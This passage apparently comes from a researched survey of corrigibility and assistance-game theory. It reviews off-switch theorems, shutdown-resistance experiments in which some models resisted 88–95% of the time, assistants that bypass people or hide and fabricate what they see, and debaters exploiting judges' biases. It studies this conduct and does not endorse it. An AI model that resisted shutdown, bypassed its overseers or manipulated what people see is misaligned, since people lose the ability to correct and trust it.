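The argument is weaker for gaps in a person's preferences. Suppose the would-be emigrant can stay and receive $1,000. She might give this up for the chance to move, then give up moving to stay without the money. But she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this reply to Thornley, and a formal version of it to Petersen, and conclude that a rational person doesn't have to be able to rank every pair of options. Incomparable options are therefore the strongest case for the objection, since a person who can't rank them may not be making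 a mistake that an assistant could correct.

### An assistant that learns from choices before it acts

The original off-switch game simply gives the assistant a belief about what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have the assistant form this belief from the human's choices. A signalling game is one in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here it has four steps:

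1. The human, who has a private utility function, sends a set of choices. In the paper's example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter.
2. The assistant uses these choices to update a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible utility functions.
3. The assistant considers a new option x. It can carry out x, do nothing and keep the status quo o, or wait for the human.
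4. If the assistant waits, the human picks x or o.

Both players receive the human's utility. The results depend on how she chooses and on whether the assistant is uncertain about her utilities.

| Human | Assistant is certain | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Waiting is as good as the best alternative | Waiting is always optimal |
| Chooses with random noise | Waiting is never optimal | Waiting is optimal if the uncertainty is large enough for the noise |
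| Cannot tell close options apart | Waiting is worse if x and o are close, and otherwise as good as the best alternative | It depends on how the assistant values an unresolved choice |

For a noisy human, the paper's formulas simplify to the earlier condition for a normally distributed belief, applied to the difference in value between x and o. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a noisy human.

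Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant saw 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never waited. Three others that tracked their uncertainty sometimes waited, and they made similar decisions despite calculating that uncertainty differently. The paper concludes that designers should not rely on models, such as standard neural networks, that give a best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

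The human in the table's last row makes no random errors. She picks the better option if the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, and otherwise can't choose. When she can't choose, waiting has two possible values, those of x and o, each minus a small penalty for indecision. A cautious assistant waits only if the lower value is at least that of the best alternative, while a more lenient one uses the higher value. The paper repeats its conclusion that uncertainty is necessary, but by its own results this holds only when the options are too close for her to tell apart. If the gap is larger, she never errs, and even an assistant that is certain loses nothing by waiting.

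Adding a penalty for each message weakens the result for rational people too. An assistant that is certain of the person's utilities then never asks, and an uncertain one asks only if it expects the answer to be worth the penalty.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

All these humans have a single utility function. In December 2025, the same researchers considered a human with two utility functions in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. She prefers one option to another only if it is better on both. Researchers who train language models on people's preferences usually make them pick one of two answers, so she can't reply that the answers are incomparable.

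The paper assumes that she settles a forced choice by weighting her two utilities, and that the weight varies a little each time around an average t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantages of x over y on the two utilities. The probability that she picks x is then approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where τ is the standard deviation of the weight. This has the same form as the probability for a noisy human, except that the noise depends on the pair of options and is greatest when her utilities pull in opposite directions.

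Suppose moving abroad gives the would-be emigrant 4 more units of security and 3 fewer of freedom, with t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. The average advantage of moving is 0.5 and the noise is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so she chooses to move about 76% of the time. An option that gave her 0.6 more security and 0.4 more freedom would have the same average advantage, but she would choose it practically every time. An assistant that expects every choice to be equally noisy would misread at least one of these patterns. If it is also certain of her utilities, it will treat her as error-prone and never wait for her, even though she has made no mistake.

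This shows that incomparability can be mistaken for error, but it doesn't refute the idea of a true value. Benavoli and colleagues describe t as the weight she intends to use. If that is right, she has a single utility function, the weighted sum, and her choices vary around it. If t is only the average of arbitrary decisions, she has none. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so the assistant has the same problem as with the cake.

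The paper's remedy is to let her say that options are incomparable and to have the assistant learn both utilities. In one example, an assistant saw 100 choices from sets drawn from 60 options, and she could keep more than one option from each set. The assistant recovered two utility functions that would produce the same choices as hers.

Benavoli and colleagues then prove a version of the off-switch theorem for this human. If she is rational, waiting is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on both utilities. This is weaker than being optimal. If moving brings +4 security and −3 freedom, and staying brings 0 on each, she won't find moving better on both, so she will stay if the assistant waits. But moving her at once isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues expect an undecided assistant to take no action, but that is an additional rule that doesn't follow from the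 theorem.

They also limit the result to cases in which one option is better on every count, and it can fail outside those cases. Suppose the assistant is unsure how moving would affect a perfectly rational person, and considers +4 security with −3 freedom as likely as −3 security with +4 freedom. Acting is worth +0.5 on average on both counts, while waiting for her decision is worth 0 on both because she would refuse either trade. By the paper's own payoffs, acting now dominates waiting, so the assistant would act without giving her the chance to refuse.

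### Preferences that the assistant can change

An assistant that learns several utilities still assumes they stay the same while it acts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The co-authors include Russell and Dragan, who helped create the original assistance game. In the paper's model, the assistant's actions can change both the state of the world and the person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

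In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so he values the first step at −100, but that step turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, an assistant that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him. Bob would never want this before the conversion but always would afterwards. Yet Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a different story in which the change seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't determine which Bob the assistant should serve.

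Counting only a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then dislikes, with a loss of 10 per step by his new standards. The original assistance game is closest to counting only original preferences, since it fixes the reward function at the start.

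Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Her first views become locked in, or her later self suffers |
| The person as she would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help her to improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
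| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | The assistant is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| A version of her that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it may still change her |
| Every version of her, none of which may be worse off than without the assistant | Often only inaction is allowed |

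They also prove a general result about the first objective, for a person who can change once and never change back. If her long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, because enough later gains outweigh any one-off loss. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but adds others. For example, an assistant that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for the user trust it will eventually lose by showing clickbait.

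The assistant in this model already knows every reward function the person could have and what would produce it, so it would learn nothing by asking. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But their safest objective, the last in the table, can identify a better option only when all the competing standards agree, and the theorem for two utilities has the same limitation.

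### Norms instead of preferences

When a person's preferences conflict, a norm about how assistants should behave can sometimes settle what to do. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. Her preferences support both refusing and ordering, but people have views about what a good assistant should do, such as reminding her of the earlier instruction.

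Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to build AI on standards of this kind. They argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons, often at the moment of choice. A reward function may work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade off their values. In their view, a general assistant should instead follow the norms of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. If someone has not yet formed a preference about careers, these norms would also give the assistant a reason not to steer her towards one merely because the assistant's utility function ranks it highest.

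The proposal has its own problems, since people disagree about norms and norms change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on the argument and adds that current training methods fix their target when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a research agenda, and it contains no counterpart to the off-switch theorem. An assistant could follow a norm of accepting correction without calculating whether correction is worthwhile, but someone would still have to show that it will keep following the norm.

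### Uncertainty about which function, and about whether there is one

Assistance games usually handle ignorance about preferences by making the assistant more uncertain. Russell replied to Yudkowsky that an assistant with a broad enough prior will keep asking until it learns what people want. Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025) that this can't work if there is no utility function to learn. However broad its prior, the assistant considers only utility functions, so it gives no probability to the possibility that a person has none.

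Spizzirri's premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there is no correct weighting for the assistant to discover. Spizzirri goes too far in claiming that Berlin's critique shows that the assumption of a utility function is false, because Berlin's position is influential but disputed. But the standard game leaves out even the possibility that someone has no complete ranking, and that objection doesn't depend on Berlin's position.

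One reply is to give the assistant several utilities, as Benavoli and colleagues do. Spizzirri accepts that this can represent conflicting values but argues that it only postpones the problem, because when the assistant has to act, it must still weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human. Asking a human every time, Spizzirri says, doesn't scale.

The off-switch theorem was meant to ensure that the assistant asks a human, though, so the objection is that deference is burdensome, not that it is impossible. An arbitrary choice between truly incomparable options may also be harmless, provided that a series of such choices doesn't leave the person with something worse than she had. Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every such approach must fail. The paper's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through interaction with people. It offers no guarantee either,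 and Spizzirri concedes that the system's values might drift away from human ones.

### Which guarantees carry over to richer models

Defenders of the theorems reply that a single utility function was only a convenient simplification. Researchers can describe preferences with several utilities, with ranges instead of exact numbers, or with rules for what someone prefers in each circumstance. So far, they have extended the off-switch theorem to only a few of these cases.

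| Departure from a single fixed ranking | What happens to the off-switch theorem |
|---|---|
| Options too similar to tell apart | Re-proved for one decision, with conditions on the assistant's uncertainty |
| Incomparable options | Re-proved in a weaker form, for cases where one option is better on every count |
| Preference cycles | Not re-proved |
| Choices reversed by delay | Not re-proved; a simulation gives some support |
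| Preferences that the assistant can change | Not re-proved |
| Norms in place of preferences | No counterpart yet |

Adding more utilities won't produce a cycle. If every utility ranks A above B and B above C, then every utility also ranks A above C. Accounting for the flat-hunter's preferences therefore requires a different kind of model, or an argument that her cycle is a mistake.

The closest result for changing preferences is the theorem by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, but it concerns total reward over many rounds, not deference. It allows preferences to change only in ways that don't depend on the players' actions, so it doesn't cover Bob.

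*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) simulates a time-inconsistent person who discounts as the gym member does and can override the assistant. If she overrides it at every disagreement, the assistant can't carry out the consistent plan. If she is somewhat more tolerant, the assistant finds a compromise route that she accepts, and her return improves greatly. But the assistant aims for the route that someone whose preferences didn't reverse would take, so the simulation assumes that the plan she made in advance is the one to serve.

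Even the re-proved results cover only a single exchange. Benavoli and colleagues do not model time or how an assistant should revise its beliefs as the world changes. They also acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the human and the assistant hold different beliefs about the facts, because the two may then make different decisions even when they want the same outcomes.

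## The view that guarantees should demand less of people

The guarantees examined so far depend on the assistant correctly inferring what someone wants, usually from their behavior. A fourth group of researchers would rather prove something more modest, for example that an assistant always waits for approval, or that its answers survive an attempt to refute them. An assistant can have these properties without inferring anyone's preferences correctly. But people still control the off switch, judge the answers and write the rules, and they can make mistakes in each of these tasks.

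### What a human and an AI must agree on

Differences in belief between a human and an assistant undermine Benavoli and colleagues' theorems, but in principle the two could talk until their beliefs match. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much talking this would take.

The analysis covers M tasks and N participants, some human and some AI. Each task has D possible states of the world, and a function gives each state a value from 0 to 1, such as how well a medical treatment would turn out. The participants start with different beliefs and different information. They take turns announcing the value they expect, and the listeners rule out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. The participants agree on a task when the values they expect differ by at most ε, and they must do so with probability above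 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Nayebi also describes a method that always reaches agreement, but the bound on its number of messages includes a term proportional to D. A task that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion.

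Real participants can't do these calculations exactly, so Nayebi also considers ones who estimate each other's expectations by sampling. The bound on their computing time is exponential in D. Even for two participants with shared starting beliefs, one task and very loose tolerances, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is only an upper limit for one method, so agreement may not take that long. The lower limit is more informative, since any method of this kind may need about a million samples before the first message if two participants' beliefs differ by only one part in a million because they disagree about one rare event.

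This analysis models human error as limited computation and small random noise in the messages. The proof requires noise with a suitable distribution, and Nayebi reports that uniform noise, for example, is not enough. Someone with confirmation bias violates a more basic assumption, because she ignores announcements that should change her mind. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A patient and an assistant who both expect a treatment to be worth 0.7 meet the criterion for agreement even if its true value is 0.2.

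Nayebi concludes that designers should look for a small set of objectives that people can agree on, rather than try to encode all human values.

### Deference as a fixed priority

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which first appeared in 2025, proposes such a set. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't try to influence whether they do. Nayebi's assistant has five objectives, ranked by priority.

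| Objective | How the assistant scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| Switch access | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing what remains possible, compared with doing nothing |
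| Task | The ordinary value of the outcome, between −B and B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, and the gaps between the weights enforce the priorities. Suppose B is 10 and any violation of the low-impact objective incurs the full penalty. Weights of 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. The assistant gains 200 on deference by waiting when it could have acted. It could lose at most 100 + 40 + 20 = 160 on truthfulness, impact and the task combined, so it always waits.

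Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round and holds whatever the person knows and however often she errs. Unlike the assistant in the off-switch game, which waits because it is uncertain, Nayebi's has waiting as an objective, so learning more never gives it a reason to stop waiting. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection about fully updated deference. The drawback is that the assistant asks even when the answer makes things worse, so a toddler in a self-driving car would still be able to switch it off.

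Human error therefore doesn't change whether the assistant defers, but it can stop the person from benefiting. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. To show that the person benefits, Nayebi also assumes that switching off is worth at least zero on average and that the person is "vigilant". A vigilant person always stops an action if, given everything she has seen and heard, she should expect it to be worse than switching off.

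Vigilance rules out approving bad actions, but not blocking good ones. The anxious person who blocks every bad action and 12% of the good ones is vigilant. An off-switch assistant bypassed her, while Nayebi's assistant waits for her decision and brings her about 8.7 each time. Someone who approves everything is not vigilant. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise, she loses 1 per decision on average, even though the assistant always waits for her. An off-switch assistant that knew her habits would have switched itself off. The low-impact objective would help if the harm were irreversible, but it might not prevent a bad purchase that she could make up for later. Nayebi calls the assumptions about vigilance mild, but that is hard to accept when a person has to check hundreds of proposals a day.

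A second theorem allows for an assistant that has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an impact it should have avoided is at most

C · (planning error + 4 × model error), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

Each Δ is a margin by which a higher objective outweighs the lower ones. With the weights above, the margins are 40, 40 and 20, so C is 0.1. If both errors are 0.02, the probability of failure is at most 1%. Errors that small are a demanding standard because the total score can vary by 420 units. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the largest error in any situation. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi suggested that an ordinary score learned from human or AI feedback could supply the task objective. Any bias the raters share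 would then become part of the model error.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires every margin to exceed the most the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds. Nayebi's conditions on the weights make this impossible unless the discount factor is below 0.1, so a reward in the next round must count for less than a tenth of the same reward now. The bound on failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round. As printed, the condition for net benefit requires every round to bring at least B, the highest value possible, and even then leaves no room for error. A better proof may exist, since whether the assistant has waited depends only on its current move, but for now only the single-round results are of practical use.

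The theorems also assume that the assistant has these objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every assistant that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the first version of the paper, but says in the published version that it is not a turn-key solution for current language models.

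### How hard it is to build an AI that accepts shutdown

Proposals like Nayebi's assume that an ordinary capable AI would resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for this assumption is incomplete, at least in the most important situation, where an AI is about to cause an existential catastrophe and someone asks it to stop.

One result Thorstad criticizes is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an AI that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that this describes the AI's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. Similarly, a dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but may still drop it when told to. An urgent request is also evidence of danger, so hearing one should raise the AI's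 estimate of the chance of disaster. And an AI that cares about people's wishes may object to ignoring a request, which contradicts Thornley's assumption that only the results matter to it.

The argument from evidence is the same as the off-switch argument, so it depends on how reliable people's requests are, though less so when the possible harm is enormous. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the opposite view by showing that future AI will be badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but says this needs a separate argument.

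Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations an AI never met in training. The theorem treats every reward function that fits the training as equally likely. Thorstad objects that, under this assumption, an AI trained not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an albino snake alone than to steal it, whereas real systems carry over much of what they learn.

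Experiments on whether AI models accept being shut down have had mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points to a later test by researchers at Google DeepMind, in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. If the resistance came from ambiguous instructions, part of the problem was another kind of human error.

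Thorstad also complains that some remedies make AI less useful. One method trains an AI to have no preference between a short life and a long one, so it chooses between them at random. If it could collect 1 coin in a short life and 100 in a long one, it would average 50.5, while an ordinary AI would collect 100. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, offers a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance, using the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the more unusual option of making shutdown the AI's primary goal. Such an AI would have a reason to provoke its own shutdown, which the usual definition of corrigibility rules out.

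### Debate before a fallible judge

Even a vigilant person can't stop a bad action if she can't tell that it is bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs argue for opposing answers in short statements. A human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose an AI has drafted a contract of 1,000 clauses and says that none contains a loophole. The judge doesn't have time to read them all, but if a second AI points to a loophole in clause 612, she only has to check that clause.

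Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who examines answers directly can settle only questions in the class NP, for which a correct "yes" has a short proof. If two perfect debaters compete before her, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but because the judge was a program, the result is little evidence about human error.

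The original theory allowed the honest debater an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

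The judge can also be inconsistent. In that version, each human answer is an independent random draw, so the same question can get a "yes" today and a "no" tomorrow. The honest side must win a single debate with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict then makes the probability of error as small as desired.

Repetition works because the errors are independent. Two judges might both answer 70% of questions correctly but make different kinds of errors. The first has a 70% chance of being right each time, on any question. The second is always wrong on one kind of question, which makes up 30% of the total, and always right on the rest.

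| Judgements per question | First judge, majority correct | Second judge, majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

Replacing the second judge with a panel doesn't help if its members share the same blind spot. Debate can make this worse, because the debaters influence which step reaches the judge, and a dishonest debater will look for the kind of step she gets wrong. Such shared leanings are realistic. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates, and rhetorical tactics shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

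The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer by human judgement, so they remain true even if people share a bias. Debate finds the answer that people would reach if they checked every step with care. If careful people would all make the same mistake, the honest debater has to defend that mistake. The guarantee survives random error, but it doesn't ensure a true answer when the judge is biased.

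In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address a different weakness. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater can make an argument so convoluted that its honest opponent can't find the flaw with a reasonable amount of computation. In the new version, one AI breaks the question into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each claim is. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that tiny changes in these probabilities would not change the final answer. However, the judge still has to be right about the claims that reach her.

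*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. The developer must show that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. A shared bias threatens the second claim, because an AI could also win debates by exploiting the judge's bias.

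### Proofs about a written specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes guarantees that don't depend on a person's verdict on each action, so a hurried veto or a moment of temptation can't invalidate them. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. The verifier may instead prove a bound on the probability of failure.

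The main objection is that people still have to write the specification, or at least approve it. Suppose a hospital specifies that a robot must never give a patient more than the prescribed dose of any drug. The verifier may prove that the robot obeys, but if the hospital forgot that two of the drugs are dangerous together, the proof doesn't protect patients against that combination. Carey raised this problem with the sign error, since a correct proof about the wrong objective doesn't make an AI safe. Writing a specification does give people time to think, test it and consult each other, which should remove many of the random errors they make in everyday choices. But adding more reviewers won't reveal the drug interaction if none of them knows about it.

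## Whether deference survives when people err and see only part of the facts

The four views first disagree about how human error affects an assistant's reasons to defer to people and keep them informed. The off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the human knows the value of the assistant's proposed action. If the person and the assistant each know only some of the facts, an assistant with exactly the person's goals can have a reason to bypass them, even if the person makes no mistakes.

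### An off switch when each side knows only part

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-authored, keeps the rules of the original game, except that each player gets a private observation and may not know the state of the world.

In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0.

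| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which no other pair of policies can beat. Always waiting does worse even though she reasons perfectly, because she can't see which code it is. She therefore refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1.

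A small extension of the example separates the effect of her errors from that of her missing information. Suppose she gives the opposite of her intended answer at rate e. For legacy code, acting at once is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 2e − 0.5, so the assistant bypasses her even if she never errs. If the assistant tells her which code it has written, she intends to allow legacy code only on version 1.0. Waiting is then worth 1.5 − 2e, so the assistant waits if e is below 0.25. The missing information reversed the assistant's incentive to wait, whereas error, once she has that information, only reduces the advantage of waiting, as in the original game, until none is left at e = 0.25.

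The paper proves the general version for rational people. Always waiting is optimal if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, even if she is ignorant of much else, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. But the assistant never needs to ask someone who has no useful information of her own, or who can tell it everything she has observed.

### When more information means less deference

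Between these extremes, an assistant does not always ask more often as the person learns more. The paper shows this in a second example, with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0. The assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she agrees on 1.1 as well. Her answers are now always right for code B but wrong for code A on both 1.0 and 1.1. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

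She has less control but a better outcome. More generally, extra information can never lower the players' expected payoff when both follow the best joint plan. According to the paper, the lost control could still matter because the payoff function may leave out some of what she wants.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* describes an assistant that fixes bugs, sometimes adding new ones, for a user who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks the user when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

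Limited communication has equally odd effects. In one example, the assistant can find itself in any of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell her which of the rare situations has arisen, and it acts alone in the common one. It may then wait in only 1% of cases, or fewer. With three messages it can describe its situation exactly, and it always waits again. (With the printed payoffs, always waiting does equally well in the two-message case, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie.)

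These joint plans require people to reason carefully about the assistant's behavior. In the file example, someone who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. The paper also considers a person with more limited reasoning, who judges the action by her own observation and ignores what the question implies. Experiments on games in which players can't coordinate beforehand suggest that people typically reason only one or two steps ahead. Finding the best joint plan is also NP-hard, so in large problems even a computer may fail to find it.

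For this person, knowing more can lower the payoff. Suppose only she can tell apart three equally likely situations, and only the assistant knows which of two equally likely cases, A or B, applies.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the person knows the exact situation, she refuses in situation 2, where the action is worth −0.5 on average. The assistant then always waits, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can only tell whether it is situation 3, she agrees in the other two. The assistant then asks in case A and switches itself off in case B, and the payoff rises to 1/2. A person who understood why the assistant was asking could get at least 1/2 with full information too, so it is her limited reasoning that gives this assistant a reason to prefer that she know less.

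All these results concern a single round in which asking is free. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), studies assistants that choose what a person sees. They say an action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, by adding noise or deleting details, without knowing the true state. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, although she will be less certain.

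Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for an assistant to interfere with what a person sees. One is to convey what the assistant knows. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of ten versions of a program. She can see which are available, while the assistant can see which will work with her other software. If the assistant can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones, even if she acts optimally. It wouldn't need to if it could tell her which versions work. If she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged in this way, over the whole policy rather than each deletion, there is always an optimal solution without it.

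An assistant may also interfere to find out what a short-sighted person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job and always picks her immediate favourite. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processing and a little about the make of its main processor. Neither machine specialises in graphics, so her choice would reveal only the minor preference. The assistant therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine. She loses at most 1 unit now, and the assistant learns how to make a later choice worth 10.

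This trick is unnecessary if she plays optimally, because she can use her pick as a code, taking the first machine to signal that she prefers graphics machines. Emmons and colleagues find such a code implausible unless the two have agreed on it. If they can talk, though, she can just state her preference. Biechy and colleagues would prohibit a fabrication like this trick even in a test for bias.

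### Withholding facts to prevent a mistake

The third reason is human irrationality, and it can apply even if neither side has any private information. A Boltzmann person errs more often when she believes that the options are close in value. If one option is better by g, her expected loss from choosing badly is

g / (1 + exp(g/β))

The loss is small when the gap g is tiny, because mistakes do little harm, and when g is huge, because she rarely makes them. It is largest when g is about 1.3β.

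Suppose option A beats option B by either 10 or 1, with equal probability, and β = 1. If the assistant tells the person nothing more, she expects a gap of 5.5, chooses B about 0.4% of the time and loses about 0.022 on average. If it tells her the true gap, she almost never errs when the gap is 10 but errs 27% of the time when it is 1. Her average loss is then about 0.135, six times as much, so an assistant that shares her goal does better by withholding the size of the gap.

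A communication channel does not help, because neither player has anything private to tell the other. Perfect rationality does, since she would then choose A either way. But the need to withhold does not fade steadily as people become more rational:

| Noise level β | Average loss if told nothing | Average loss if told the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
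| 5 | 1.37 | 0.82 |

The advantage switches at a β of about 1.65. A person noisier than this makes mistakes even when the gap is 10, and telling her about such a large gap prevents more harm than telling her about a small gap causes. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in their own example, where a user chooses between two settings for a command. The assistant can show the user either a full manual or a summary that says which setting is better but not by how much. On the scale used here, the summary is better if β is below about 1.3.

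This argument for withholding is narrow, because in both examples the withheld fact doesn't affect which option is best. When it does, sharing the fact can help. If A is equally likely to beat B by 10 or lose to it by 1, then at β = 1 a person who knows only those odds loses about 0.55 on average, while one who knows the true gap loses 0.135.

The result also depends on the Boltzmann formula. Emmons and colleagues motivate their example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the formula doesn't include length. She makes the extra errors only because she knows that little is at stake. Someone who picks the wrong option 5% of the time regardless of the stakes would lose 0.275 on average in the first example, whether or not she knew the gap.

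Emmons and colleagues used a simulated shopping game to test how many products an assistant should hide from a shopper. The shopper chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. She could see one attribute of each product, and the assistant knew the other attribute for two of them. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her, even though it knew less than she did. When she was more rational, hiding too many products destroyed information she could have used.

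### Training on the judgements of people who see only part

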